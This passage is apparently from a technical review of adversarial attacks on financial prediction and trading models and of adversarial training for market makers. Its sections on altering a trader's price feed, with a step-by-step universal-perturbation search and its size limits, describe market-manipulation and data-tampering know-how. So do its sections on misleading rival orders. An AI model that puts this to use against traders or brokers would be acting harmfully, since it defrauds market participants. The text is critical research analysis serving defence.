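No published study appears to have trained an order-book predictor on adversarial orders. Prata and colleagues planned to add adversarial tests to their open-source benchmark but did not report any. The gap between random and chosen orders on Ford suggests that random noise, as in the StochLOB predictor described earlier, would be a weak substitute. The closest use of adversarial training is in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026), which trains a market maker against an opponent that changes market conditions such as the price trend but does not place misleading orders.

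Computing time is one obstacle to adversarial training. Goldblum and colleagues trained their perceptron on 3,000 batches of 3,000 examples. Running the full attack on all nine million examples, at up to 200 gradient steps each, could take as many as 1.8 billion gradient calculations, although the search often stops early. Training against universal sequences would take much less computation because one sequence serves many examples. It would also match the attack that an outsider could more plausibly attempt.

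The training would also have to use orders that a trader could actually place, and the defended model would need to keep an edge of about three percentage points on ordinary data. In image recognition, making a model resistant to attack often lowers its accuracy on ordinary data, and a drop of even a few points would erase these predictors' edge.

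## 2020 to 2025: Small changes to a trader's price feed

An attacker can avoid the costs and risks of placing orders by altering a trader's copy of the market's prices. Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020) name three ways to do this in *When Bots Take Over the Stock Market*, an earlier version of their 2021 paper. An intruder could intercept the connection between a broker and one trading program, which would deceive only that trader. A dishonest broker could send false prices to all its clients, or an outsider could break into an honest broker's systems and do the same.

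The victim's orders still go to the real market, so a program might read a price of $170.04 and then buy at $170.00. Its records would show this small discrepancy, although a dishonest broker could also falsify the trade confirmation.

### One pattern for every window

These experiments target a predictor that uses 25 minutes of prices to forecast whether the stock will rise or fall over the next five minutes. It divides the 25 minutes into five blocks. For each block, it computes the change in the average closing price since the previous block, the standard deviation of the closing prices, and their slope. With the hour and minute, this makes 17 inputs. Nehemya and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and an LSTM on these inputs.

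The attacker may change only the closing prices, and wants the forecast to be "increase" whatever the market is doing. Because nobody can compute a fresh attack for prices that have not yet arrived, the attacker prepares a universal perturbation v, a list of 25 small price changes. It has to satisfy

TFR(f(X + v), y) > δ and ‖v‖ ≤ ε.

TFR, the targeted fooling rate, is the share of windows in the set X for which the model f forecasts the target y. The attacker chooses the minimum success rate δ and the maximum size ε. The search works as follows:

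1. Start with v = 0.
2. Add v to a small batch of past windows and count the forecasts of "increase". If their share already exceeds δ, go to the next batch.
3. Otherwise, look for the smallest further change that brings the batch above δ. This takes repeated small gradient steps, with the gradient running back through the averages and slopes to the closing prices.
4. Add this change to v. If v is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε.
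5. Continue through the batches until the share across all past windows exceeds δ.

In Nehemya and colleagues' published code, each batch has eight windows and the search aims for 95 per cent. The length of the perturbation v may not exceed 0.2 per cent of the share price, and no single minute's price may change by more than 0.075 per cent.

They trained the predictors on data up to 1 January 2018 and computed the perturbations from 120 windows on the next three trading days. They then tested them on 200 new windows from each of the following six weeks. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that were "increase", averaged over Google, Amazon, BlackRock, IBM and Apple:

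| Model | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | All weeks | Random noise | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 99 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 80 | 88 | 93 | 53 | 52 |
| Convolutional | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 78 | 86 | 92 | 53 | 52 |
| LSTM | 99 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 81 | 89 | 93 | 52 | 51 |

The average change to a closing price was between 0.02 and 0.03 per cent, or about four cents on a $170 share. Results were similar for 15 stocks in three price ranges, from around $100 to over $900. An attacker who edits a feed does not need more capital for expensive stocks, unlike someone placing orders.

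Each weekly test set contained 100 rises and 100 falls, which is why the predictors forecast "increase" about half the time without an attack. Because half the windows rose, a predictor that forecasts "increase" 93 per cent of the time under attack must still be right in 43 to 57 per cent of cases, so the attacker controls the direction of the forecast without making it reliably wrong.

Random noise of the same average size hardly changed the share of "increase" forecasts, because the individual forecasts it changed went both ways. It changed 15 to 17 per cent of forecasts, compared with 41 to 43 per cent for the computed perturbation. The paper calls these figures error rates, but the code counts changed forecasts. They can't be error rates, because the predictors were already wrong a third of the time without noise. The comparison somewhat favours the attack, because the noise covers all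 25 minutes, whereas each step of the search changes only the eight or so most influential ones. A fairer control would keep the sizes of the computed changes and randomise their signs.

The attack was weakest in the fifth week, 2 to 8 February 2018, when the market fell sharply several times. Volatility explains this better than Nehemya and colleagues' suggestion that it is hard to make a model forecast a rise while the whole market is dropping. A change of a few cents matters less when prices are moving a lot. Random noise, which is not aimed at a rise or a fall, also had less effect on the fully connected network, changing 22 per cent of its forecasts in the first week and 7 per cent in the fifth.

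The tests used separate windows, so a live attack would have the same alignment problem as the universal order sequences. If the trading program stores the prices it receives, the altered prices would shift position as the window moves, and the pattern would line up with only some of its forecasts. If the program instead downloads the whole window again for each forecast, the attacker can realign the pattern each time.

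### Why the predictors were right 67 per cent of the time

Without an attack, the predictors were about 67 per cent accurate, much more than the daily stock predictors in earlier sections. Nehemya and colleagues write that any accuracy above 50 per cent can support a profitable strategy, but their code suggests that the high accuracy comes from a flaw in the labels. The correct answer is "increase" if the average closing price over the next five minutes is higher than the average over the last five, and part of that difference is known before the forecast. Some of the order-book labels described earlier have the same flaw.

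It is possible to calculate how much accuracy this produces when prices are completely unpredictable. Let e₂ to e₅ be the one-minute changes between the last five closing prices, and e₆ to e₁₀ the five changes that follow. The next average minus the last average is

(e₂ + 2e₃ + 3e₄ + 4e₅)/5 + (5e₆ + 4e₇ + 3e₈ + 2e₉ + e₁₀)/5.

The first term is already known at the time of the forecast. If the changes are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the two terms have variances in the ratio 30 to 55. A program that forecasts the sign of the first term is then right with probability

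1/2 + arcsin(√(30/85))/π ≈ 0.70.

A model that uses only the slope of the last five closing prices, one of the predictors' inputs, is right 68 per cent of the time. A model could therefore match the reported accuracy without any information about the future. The results give no reason to think that these predictors could make money.

This also helps explain why such small changes are enough. A stock with an annual volatility of 20 per cent typically moves about 0.06 per cent a minute. If an attacker lowers the first two of its last five closing prices by 0.075 per cent and raises the last two by the same amount, the slope is positive about 93 per cent of the time on a random price path. If the typical movement doubles to 0.12 per cent, the figure drops to about 77 per cent. Nehemya and colleagues measured similar figures in normal and turbulent weeks respectively. The networks may well use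 other inputs too, but changing the slope of the last few prices would account for most of the result.

### Attacking a model the attacker has never seen

Nehemya and colleagues also tested transfer attacks, computing perturbations on one network and using them on the other two. For IBM and Apple, 93 to 95 per cent of forecasts became "increase", about as many as when the attacker had access to the target model.

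They attribute this to the fact that all three models process prices identically. Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues (2025), in *The Black Tuesday Attack*, give a more general reason, drawn from research on images. Models trained on similar data tend to learn the same patterns, including fragile ones that a small change can destroy. Here the fragile pattern is probably the slope of the last five prices, which any competent model would learn from this label.

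The test favours the attacker, though, because the substitute and target models differed only in architecture. They shared the same stock, training months, inputs and label, all of which a real outsider would have to guess. The danger is greatest for people who download the same open-source trading program and leave its settings unchanged, a case Nehemya and colleagues single out.

### Detecting altered prices

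A trader could reject a falsified feed before it reaches the predictor. Nehemya and colleagues trained two detectors on the predictor's 17 inputs, using 20,000 windows, 10 per cent of which contained a perturbation. One detector labels a window by a majority vote of the five most similar training examples. The other is a small neural network with two hidden layers.

According to the training log in the published code, the neural network's final accuracy on its own training data was 94.1 per cent. A detector that labelled every window "normal" would score 90 per cent. The errors, 5.9 per cent of all windows, could be missed attacks, false alarms or a mixture. The detector would miss 59 per cent of the altered windows if every error were a missed attack, or reject 6.6 per cent of the genuine ones if every error were a false alarm. That rejection rate would mean about 26 false alarms a day for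 a program that checks its window every minute.

The researchers also trained both detectors on the same two perturbations they later used to test them, one for "increase" and one for "decrease". A trader would not have this advantage. An attacker can compute a new pattern in minutes, and a new pattern is much harder to recognise than a known one.

Nehemya and colleagues also consider comparing prices from several brokers, which does not require knowing the pattern. An attacker who controls one feed can't change the others. The trader has to pay for a second feed and may lose time waiting for it, which matters most to the fastest traders. Two brokers may record different trades as the last one in a minute, so small differences between feeds are normal and the trader has to choose a tolerance. An attacker would then need to keep every change within it. At the code's limit of 0.075 per cent,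 the largest change on a $170 share is about 13 cents, which should stand out in a stock whose spread is a cent or two.

### Retraining on altered prices

Nehemya and colleagues also tried adversarial training. They replaced part of the fully connected network's training data with windows containing the perturbations, then trained a new network on the mixture.

| Share of altered training windows | Accuracy | Forecasts matching the attacker's target |
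|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.8% | 94.4% |
| 10% | 65.7% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 67.6% | 88.2% |
| 30% | 61.7% | 76.2% |
| 40% | 55.0% | 71.3% |

At the highest share, the attacker still obtained the desired forecast 71 per cent of the time, and the predictor had lost almost 15 points of accuracy. This is close to worthless as a defence. The result does not show, however, that adversarial training always conflicts with accuracy in price prediction.

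The recipe was weak because it trained the new networks on only two fixed perturbations, computed in advance on the original network, whereas standard adversarial training computes fresh ones at every step. The researchers then tested the new networks with the same two perturbations. An attack computed against a new network directly might succeed more than 71 per cent of the time, so the table probably overstates the defence's strength.

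The code also computes the labels for the altered windows from the altered prices. If a perturbation raises the average of the last five closing prices, the code labels a small real increase as a decrease. Some examples meant to teach the network to ignore the attack may therefore have taught it something false.

Moreover, the code measures accuracy on a held-out part of the mixed data, which also contains altered windows, so the drop from 69.8 to 55.0 per cent does not reflect performance on ordinary prices alone. Accuracy on ordinary prices probably still fell. If the network trained on 40 per cent altered data was right on half of the altered windows, it must have been right on about 58 per cent of the ordinary ones to reach 55 per cent overall.

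There is good reason to expect accuracy and robustness to conflict in this task. If the predictors' accuracy comes from the slope of the last few prices, and the attacker can reverse that slope, a model can resist the attack only by relying less on its best input. Better training would not remove this conflict. It might be milder for a predictor that combines many sources of information, some of which the attacker cannot alter. The experiments that used adversarial training to improve accuracy sometimes raised it a little, but they perturbed a hidden layer and did not test altered prices, so they do not show whether this conflict exists.

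### Bending a 20-day forecast

An attack can make a forecast mislead a trader without making it much less accurate. In *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) attacked N-HiTS, a neural network that forecasts a series of future values. The model used 100 days of prices to forecast the next 20. It was trained on 360 stocks from the S&P 500, and the attacks used 72 others. The attacker had full access to the model and could change each daily price by up to 2 per cent of the stock's median price, far more than in the one-minute attack.

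Many attacks simply try to make the forecast as wrong as possible. Luszczynski instead chose the slope of the forecast, m, as the target, and used gradient steps to reduce

c × e^(−tdm),

where t is 1 for an upward trend and −1 for a downward one, and c and d are positive constants. The loss shrinks as the slope moves in the chosen direction. One version of the attack measures the slope between the first and last points of the forecast, and another uses the line of best fit through all the points.

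| Attack | Slope between endpoints | Slope of best fit | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.034 | 0.022 | $2.15 |
| Maximise the error | 0.035 | 0.024 | $3.38 |
| Endpoints, upward | 0.068 | 0.028 | $2.26 |
| Endpoints, downward | −0.0002 | 0.018 | $2.23 |
| Best fit, upward | 0.054 | 0.050 | $2.49 |
| Best fit, downward | 0.016 | −0.005 | $2.71 |

Slopes are in dollars per day. The conventional attack raised the average error by more than half but barely changed the slope. The endpoint attack doubled the slope while adding only 11 cents to the error, so a firm that monitored only the size of its forecasting errors could easily miss it. Even when it changed prices by at most 0.5 per cent, the endpoint attack raised the slope by 30 per cent.

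Doubling the slope took only a modest change to the forecasts. Luszczynski measured the slope over 200 days, on a curve that averages overlapping 20-day forecasts. The forecast rise over that period grew from about $7 to $14, which an attacker can achieve by lowering the start of the curve a few dollars and raising the end. A trader acts on the latest 20-day forecast, and these figures do not measure how far the attack can change that forecast. Luszczynski did not simulate any trades.

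Luszczynski trained a four-layer convolutional network to distinguish altered prices from genuine ones, to test whether a trader could detect the attacks. It was right 52 per cent of the time against the endpoint attack and 56 per cent against the best-fit attack. These percentages are consistent with a test of 72 genuine and 72 altered series, for which the standard error is about 4 points, so neither result is clearly better than guessing. The detector's specificity was only 26 to 28 per cent. If specificity has its usual meaning, the share of genuine series the detector accepts, a trader who relied on it would discard most of their genuine data.

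The detector did much better against a third kind of attack, in which a generative network produces an entire price series. It recognised these series with 93 per cent accuracy because the generator kept producing nearly the same shape, a large rise followed by a steep fall. The forecaster apparently predicted a rebound after the fall.

The slope attacks are easier to catch in practice than the detector's near-chance results suggest. The detector had to judge each series on its own, but daily closing prices are public, so anyone can compare them with a second source. A 2 per cent error in yesterday's close of a large US company would be obvious.

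Luszczynski considered adversarial training infeasible for this model because it would need a separate file for every 100-day segment of the training data. That seems to be a limit of the software used, since a training program can perturb each batch in memory without saving it to a file. Luszczynski acknowledged that adversarial training still needs testing, and cited work in which it helped classifiers of other time series.

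### One false price and two years of trades

None of these experiments measured financial losses. Nehemya and colleagues assumed that an attacker who controls the forecast also controls the trading system, but the rules that turn forecasts into orders can cancel or magnify the effect of a forecasting error. In *The Ephemeral Threat*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2025) examined the whole system. Their attacker intercepts the data from the broker and changes the price of one stock on one day, by an amount small enough to pass for a transmission error. The attacker knows neither the model nor the trading rules, so cannot work out which day to choose or how large the change should be.

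The target was a trading system that used an LSTM to forecast the next day's prices of 38 stocks and rules to turn the forecasts into trades. Without an attack, it gained 25 per cent in a 666-day simulation. The researchers reran the simulation with alterations on each day. Apruzzese and Rizvani report in *SAMLAF*, a summary of the project, that more than 60 per cent of the alterations reduced the final return. In the example they show, the alteration barely changed the LSTM's forecasts, and the system still made a profit, though a smaller one.

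A threshold explains how an almost invisible forecasting error can do this. In a later version of the system, which Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, used to study manipulated headlines, the rule for prices alone starts from the expected return

Δ = (forecast price − current price) / current price.

The system buys if Δ is above a threshold τ, bets on a fall if Δ is below −τ, and otherwise holds cash. Each position uses a fixed fraction of the available capital.

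Suppose the threshold τ is 0.5 per cent, a stock costs $100.00 and the forecast is $100.51. The expected return is 0.51 per cent, so the system buys. If an attacker changes the current price to $100.02 and the forecast stays the same, the expected return falls to 0.49 per cent and the system keeps its cash. When a different stock passes the threshold the next day, only the attacked system has cash to buy it. The two systems now own different shares, so they will earn different returns, have different amounts to invest and be free to buy at different times, even if every later price and forecast is identical.

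The difference does not always hurt the victim. The stock the victim missed might have fallen, or the cash might have gone into a better one. Apruzzese and Rizvani point out that an alteration can raise the final profit, and Rizvani and colleagues saw this happen with some of the altered headlines. An attacker who cannot predict whether a change will raise or lower the profit is close to making changes at random.

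That makes the 60 per cent figure hard to interpret. It compares many disturbed runs with a single undisturbed one, which may have been lucky. The researchers needed a profitable system to attack, and a system chosen for its profit on one stretch of history has often been lucky. If the undisturbed run had a higher return than 60 per cent of the runs that trivial random disturbances would produce, then those disturbances would reduce the return as often as the attack did, and the attack would have contributed nothing.

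A suitable control would apply random changes of the same size, upwards and downwards, to randomly chosen stocks and days, and record how often and by how much the final return falls. Such changes might be just as harmful as the attack, because the attacker in this study chooses almost blindly. A further control could leave the prices alone and cancel one randomly chosen trade in each run, which would show directly whether the undisturbed run was unusually good. The share of alterations that had no effect also matters. If 60 per cent reduced the return and nearly all the rest changed nothing, the case for a harmful attack would be much stronger than if the other 40 per cent increased it.

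The 666 runs are weaker evidence than 666 independent trials would be, because they all share one price history and one undisturbed result, and alterations on neighbouring days may cause the same missed trade. If the runs were independent and each had an even chance of causing harm, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points, and 60 per cent would be far from chance. Repeating the experiment with different starting dates, portfolios and retrained networks would provide much better evidence.

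If the losses come mainly from the threshold, changing the trading rule may help more than retraining the predictor. A system could increase the size of a position gradually with the expected return, so that a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 per cent reduces the purchase slightly instead of cancelling it. This would mean more small trades and higher trading costs, and a large enough error would still cause a bad trade.

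## 2020 to 2026: Reinforcement-learning traders, attacked and trained against an adversary

Rizvani and colleagues attacked a trading system in which a hand-written threshold turned tiny forecasting errors into missed trades. A reinforcement-learning trader learns its own rule from simulated profits and losses, so its owner has no threshold to inspect or smooth. An attacker can target the agent's actions directly.

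### Altering what the agent sees

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies* (Faghan, Piazza and colleagues, 2020) attacked two trading agents that used deep Q-networks, which combine Q-learning with a neural network. The simpler agent traded one share at a time on one-minute prices of Russian stocks from 2015 and 2016. The other came from TensorTrade, an open-source trading framework, and traded bitcoin on hourly data from 2020. Its 181 possible actions combined buying or selling with different trade sizes and exit rules.

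The attacker sits between the data source and the agent, knows the agent's weights, and changes only the most recent set of inputs. This position is plausible. Faghan and colleagues cite a 2018 security review in which 64 per cent of the trading applications examined sent data unencrypted. Knowing the weights is harder, although they suggest that an attacker could train an imitation of the agent by watching its actions.

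Against the simpler agent, the sign-of-the-gradient attack described earlier changed the action in 66 per cent of 31,779 attempts when applied at every step, and in 98 per cent of 286 attempts when applied at about one step in a hundred. The attack was far weaker against TensorTrade's agent, succeeding in 6 of 242 attempts. Faghan and colleagues counted a success there only if the agent switched between buying, selling and waiting.

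The financial damage to TensorTrade's agent was small. The agent started with $10,000 and ten bitcoin, together worth around $80,000 at the beginning of 2020. In the published plots, attacks that aimed for a particular action reduced its net worth by roughly $2,000 at most. Attacks that aimed only to change the action cost it no more than about $250, and one of them may have left it slightly richer. That attack reduced the agent's reward by up to 140 million units, which is comparable to its whole reward. The reward is a very poor measure of money lost because it is based on the Sharpe ratio, which becomes enormous when returns barely vary.

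Some of the altered inputs could not have come from any real price. In one example, the latest hourly return changes from almost zero to a fall of 3 per cent, but the relative strength index, a momentum indicator between 0 and 100 computed from the same prices, drops by only 0.3. A real fall of that size would lower the index much further. The attacker therefore could not produce these inputs by changing the price feed alone, and would need access to the agent's software after it has computed the indicators.

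Faghan and colleagues also delayed the newest inputs by one step, which requires no knowledge of the agent and no computation. They report a significant effect on reward. For the bitcoin agent, however, one step is an hour, and a time-stamp check would detect prices that old.

### A rival in the same market

An attacker without access to a trading agent's data can still trade against the agent. In *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023) trained an adversarial agent to do this in ABIDES, a market simulator in which other traders react to each order. The adversary attacked three victims: a basic reinforcement-learning trader, an ensemble of three learning algorithms, and a trader developed by an industrial partner. It started with the same budget as its victim, and its reward combined its own wealth with the change it caused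 in the victim's action probabilities.

The simulation ran each trading day with and without the attacker, over 50 days for each of three market configurations:

| Victim | Reduction in victim's returns | Attacker's own loss | Share of victim's losses from trading directly with the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 83–95% | 14–20% | 12–18% |
| Ensemble | 74–75% | 21–29% | 14–15% |
| Industrial | 64–71% | 38–43% | 10–14% |

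The abstract gives different figures for lost profit (139, 94 and 86 per cent), which are reductions per trading step rather than over the day.

The last column suggests the attacker did most of its damage indirectly, by changing the prices and orders the victim observed. Ataiefard and Hemmati conclude that the attacker made the order book unlike any the victim had encountered in training. But they did not test a trader that placed random orders with the same budget. The victims had learned to trade without a large rival, so any large newcomer might have disrupted their trading. In Miot's simulation, random orders did nearly as much damage as carefully chosen ones.

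The results also do not establish that the attack is cheap. Ataiefard and Hemmati compare the percentage of returns the victim lost with the percentage of its budget the attacker lost, and say that the attacker needed far less money than the victim lost. If "returns" means profit, the two percentages have different bases. Suppose both traders start with $1 million and the victim would normally earn $20,000 in a day. An 88 per cent reduction in returns costs the victim $17,600, while losing 17 per cent of its budget costs the attacker $170,000.

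The paper's figures also conflict. The basic and ensemble agents' reward is the change in their portfolio's value, and under attack the average reward fell from positive to negative in every configuration. That would mean they lost money and their returns fell by more than 100 per cent, not by the reported 74 to 95 per cent.

Ataiefard and Hemmati call the attack "gray-box" because the attacker does not know the victim's weights or code. But during training the attacker receives the victim's action and the resulting profit at every step, and its reward requires the victim's action probabilities. They say that many platforms make trading decisions public. Some do, but stock exchanges normally publish trades without names, and no exchange has access to the probabilities inside a trader's program. A real attacker would therefore need a transfer attack.

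### The Avellaneda–Stoikov model

Attacks of this kind prompted little work on defences. Most adversarial training of reinforcement-learning traders instead involves market makers, which train against an opponent that controls market conditions. This work starts from the model in Avellaneda and Stoikov's *High-frequency trading in a limit order book* (2008).

The market price Z follows a random walk. In the version with discrete time steps,

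Z_{n+1} = Z_n + bΔt + σW_n.

The drift b is the average price change per unit of time, σ is the volatility, and W_n is a normally distributed shock with mean zero and variance Δt. At each step, the market maker offers to buy one unit at a distance δ⁺ below the market price and to sell one unit at a distance δ⁻ above it. Orders that trade with these quotes arrive at random, at the rates

λ⁺ = A e^(−kδ⁺) and λ⁻ = A e^(−kδ⁻).

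A is the rate at which other traders' market orders arrive, and k determines how quickly the chance of a trade falls with distance.

*Limit order trading with a mean reverting reference price* describes two assumptions that lead to the exponential form. The first is that market order sizes follow a power law, so the probability that an order is larger than q is proportional to q^(−α). The second is that an order of size Q reaches a distance of (ln Q)/K into the book, where K is a constant. An order therefore reaches a quote at distance δ only if Q is larger than e^(Kδ), which has a probability proportional to e^(−αKδ). The model's k is αK.

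A market maker that ignores risk would maximise δ × A e^(−kδ) on each side, which gives δ = 1/k. With the standard values A = 140 and k = 1.5, each quote is 0.67 from the market price and trades about 51.5 times per unit of time. The two sides together earn about 69 per unit of time.

The risk comes from inventory, the number of units H that the market maker holds. Its wealth is its cash plus HZ, where Z is the price, so a market maker that has bought more than it has sold loses money when the price falls. With a volatility of σ = 2, holding ten units for one unit of time produces a gain or loss with a standard deviation of 20.

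Avellaneda and Stoikov give the market maker an exponential utility function with risk aversion γ. In their approximate solution, it centres its quotes on a reservation price instead of the market price:

r = Z − Hγσ²(T − t),

where T − t is the time left. The distance between the two quotes is γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/k). Suppose Z = 100, H = 2, γ = 0.1 and half a unit of time remains. The reservation price is 99.60, and the quotes are 98.85 and 100.35. The selling quote is much closer to the market price, so it trades more than three times as often as the buying quote, and the inventory tends to shrink.

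### Market conditions as an opponent

This solution assumes that the market maker knows b, σ, A and k, which in reality change from hour to hour. *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2020) lets an adversary choose three of them. At each of 200 steps, the market maker chooses its two quotes and the adversary chooses the drift b between −5 and 5, A between 105 and 175, and k between 1.125 and 1.875. The game is zero-sum, so the adversary gains whatever the market maker loses. Both see the time and the market maker's inventory, and learn by reinforcement learning.

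The market maker's expected gain in one step, per unit of time, is

f = λ⁺(δ⁺ + bΔt) + λ⁻(δ⁻ − bΔt) + bH.

The first two terms are the earnings from new trades, adjusted for the price change that follows each trade. The third is the change in the value of existing inventory. In the experiments, Δt is 0.005 and the drift moves the price by at most 0.025 in a step, so the third term matters most to the adversary. If the market maker holds ten units, the adversary sets b = −5 and the inventory loses 50 per unit of time, nearly three quarters of the best possible income from trading. A short position of ten units loses the same amount when the adversary sets b = 5.

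The adversary thus makes the market maker lose about 5|H| per unit of time on any position it holds. The market maker can avoid this loss only by keeping its inventory near zero, so it learns to avoid risk even though its reward does not penalise it. Random drift does not have this effect because it is as likely to help as to hurt, and a market maker whose only inputs are the time and its inventory cannot predict which. Holding inventory therefore costs nothing on average.

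Spooner and Savani prove results about a Nash equilibrium for a game with a single step. When A and k are fixed, they show that an equilibrium exists in which the adversary chooses the lowest drift if the market maker owns units and the highest if it is short. The market maker's best quotes in that case are

δ⁺ = 1/k − bΔt and δ⁻ = 1/k + bΔt.

The paper omits Δt and prints the opposite signs, but the signs here follow from its payoff. With these signs, the theorem may not hold if the price can move a long way in one step. A market maker expecting a fall would then sell much more than it bought, and the adversary might do better with a milder fall. The steps in the experiments are too small for this to happen.

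A second theorem covers an adversary that controls all three parameters. In equilibrium, this adversary also chooses the lowest A and the highest k, which makes trades as rare as possible. Spooner and Savani leave open whether this equilibrium is the only one, and they prove nothing about the game with 200 steps. For that game, they retrained each player against the other's fixed strategy and found no better strategy. This is evidence of an approximate equilibrium, but a learning algorithm can miss a better strategy.

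### What the adversary adds

The table shows results from 100,000 simulated episodes with the standard parameters and no adversary. The "risk ratio" is average final wealth divided by its standard deviation. Spooner and Savani call it a Sharpe ratio, but it does not use percentage returns, so it cannot be compared with the Sharpe ratios of stock-picking strategies.

| Training | Inventory penalty | Final wealth | Risk ratio | Spread of final inventory | Distance between quotes |
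|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | None | 67.0 ± 12.0 | 5.57 | 7.55 | 1.42 |
| Fixed parameters | 0.01 | 63.4 ± 6.8 | 9.36 | 1.45 | 1.60 |
| Random parameters | None | 66.7 ± 11.8 | 5.65 | 7.14 | 1.36 |
| Random parameters | 0.01 | 64.0 ± 6.7 | 9.54 | 1.31 | 1.60 |
| Adversary controls A | None | 66.9 ± 13.1 | 5.11 | 7.76 | 1.46 |
| Adversary controls k | None | 66.9 ± 12.7 | 5.27 | 7.92 | 1.45 |
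| Adversary controls drift | None | 65.5 ± 6.9 | 9.51 | 2.14 | 1.43 |
| Adversary controls all three | None | 65.1 ± 6.7 | 9.78 | 1.94 | 1.44 |

Training against the full adversary reduced average wealth by 3 per cent and its standard deviation by 44 per cent. The standard deviation could not fall much further, because the number of trades varies by chance, and this alone would give even a market maker with no inventory a standard deviation of roughly 6 to 7. Training against an adversary that controlled only A or k did not help, because it could make trades rarer but could not penalise the market maker for holding inventory.

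A simple inventory penalty with random parameters achieves almost the same result as the full adversary, with a risk ratio of 9.54 compared with 9.78. The adversary's main practical advantages are that nobody has to choose the size of the penalty and that the market maker quotes closer prices, which benefits its customers. Adding penalties to adversarial training gave mixed results. Spooner and Savani say that this combination always beat the same penalty with fixed or random parameters, but with a penalty of 0.01 its risk ratio was 9.43, below the 9.54 for random parameters.

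These tests measure performance in ordinary conditions. Spooner and Savani also tested the market makers with random parameters. Those trained on fixed parameters had the same average wealth as before but 98 per cent more variance. Training on random parameters reduced the increase only to 86 per cent. They say the adversarially trained market maker also did best when the test included random parameters or an active adversary, but the paper gives no wealth or risk figures for these tests. All the experiments use simulations rather than historical data because Spooner and Savani wanted a model they could analyse mathematically.

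### The option not to quote

A market maker in this game must always offer both to buy and to sell. Real market makers have some freedom to withdraw. The London Stock Exchange, for example, requires registered ones to quote for at least 90 per cent of the mandatory period. In *Robust Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023) let the market maker quote on one side only or not at all. The adversary controls the same three parameters within the same bounds. They finished training the adversary before training the market maker against it, whereas Spooner and Savani trained the two together. The test was again a simulation with the standard parameters and no adversary.

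The new options made almost no difference. For a market maker trained against the full adversary without an inventory penalty, the risk ratio was 16.54 when it always quoted, 16.61 when it could withdraw completely, and 16.64 when it could also quote on one side. The version that could withdraw completely still quoted on both sides 100.00 per cent of the time, so its small improvement must be chance. In every experiment, the market makers quoted on both sides at least 96 per cent of the time.

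One reason is that the market maker could already avoid trading by quoting far from the market price. A quote at the maximum allowed distance of 3 trades in fewer than 1 per cent of steps. Wang, Ventre and Polukarov add that the market maker can trade only one unit per side in each step, so a single quote carries little risk. An option to withdraw might matter more in a model with sudden price jumps or large orders.

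Their experiment is also a partial replication of Spooner and Savani's. The full adversary again produced the highest risk ratio, but random parameters had a very different effect than in the original, raising the ratio from 5.93 to 14.79, most of the way to the adversary's 16.54. An adversary that controlled only A, which had not helped in the original, raised it to 13.35. The standard deviation with the full adversary was only 3.5, about half what random variation in the number of trades should produce in the original model. The simulation or the way of measuring risk must therefore differ, so the sizes of the improvements in the two papers are not comparable.

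### Orders that arrive in bursts

In the Avellaneda–Stoikov model, one trade does not make another more likely, and trades do not move the price. Hao Yang and Zhenguo Xu removed both simplifications in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*. The arrival rate on each side now follows a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while:

λ_{n+1} = λ_n + κ(A − λ_n)Δt + γΔN_n.

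Here ΔN_n is 1 if the market maker's quote on that side has just traded and 0 otherwise. With γ = 20 and κ = 60, a trade raises the rate from 140 to 160, and the excess then shrinks by 30 per cent at each step. Each trade also moves the price by ξ against the market maker, up after it sells and down after it buys. In the single-step game, the market maker's best response is to move both quotes ξ further from the market price.

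The adversary controls six parameters, the original three plus κ, γ and ξ, and chooses them once at the start of an episode. The market maker's LSTM reads its last 40 observations of time and inventory, which might let it recognise that a burst of orders has begun. Yang and Xu compared this market maker with three others, trained on fixed parameters, on random values of all six parameters, and against an adversary that controlled only the original three. They tested all four in 19 simulated markets whose fixed parameters were within the ranges used in training.

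Their main measure is the average final wealth in the worst tenth of episodes. Four of the 19 markets show the pattern:

| Test market | Fixed | Random | Three-parameter adversary | Six-parameter adversary and LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.9 | 9.4 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Falling price | 9.0 | 15.2 | 10.7 | 14.2 |
| Bursts of orders | 7.4 | 15.2 | 15.1 | 24.5 |
| Rising price, few orders, bursts and price impact | −4.9 | −1.4 | 4.5 | 10.7 |

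The three-parameter adversary did better than random parameters in only 9 of the 19 markets. The new method beat that adversary in all 19 and random parameters in 18. Yang and Xu credit the LSTM, but they also widened the adversary. They didn't test the LSTM with random parameters or with the three-parameter adversary, so it is unclear how much the wider adversary contributed.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that all four market makers had learned to trade badly. The "standard" market has no bursts or price impact and uses the same parameters as Spooner and Savani's tests, in which every market maker earned between 59 and 67. In this market, the new method earned an average of 27.0, and the market maker trained in exactly these conditions earned 15.0. Yang and Xu trained for 800,000 steps, equivalent to 4,000 full episodes, while Spooner and Savani used a million episodes.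 The new method may be ahead only because it learned faster, and its lead might shrink with longer training.

The three-parameter adversary is also weaker than the one it is meant to represent. Spooner and Savani's adversary makes holding inventory costly by changing the drift at every step in response to the market maker's inventory, which an adversary that fixes the drift in advance cannot do. The finding that adversarial training often performs worse than using random parameters is therefore weak evidence about Spooner and Savani's method.

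### An adversary that changes the economy

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*, moved from market making to daily trading and from a formula to generated prices. Their agent trades one exchange-traded fund, a share in a basket of assets, and each day bets on a rise, bets on a fall or holds no position. The method works as follows:

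1. A generative adversarial network, in which one network produces data and another tries to tell them from real data, learns to produce price histories. It takes past prices and 46 US economic indicators, such as interest rates, as inputs.
2. The adversary shifts the indicators by a limited amount to produce markets in which the trading agent does badly.
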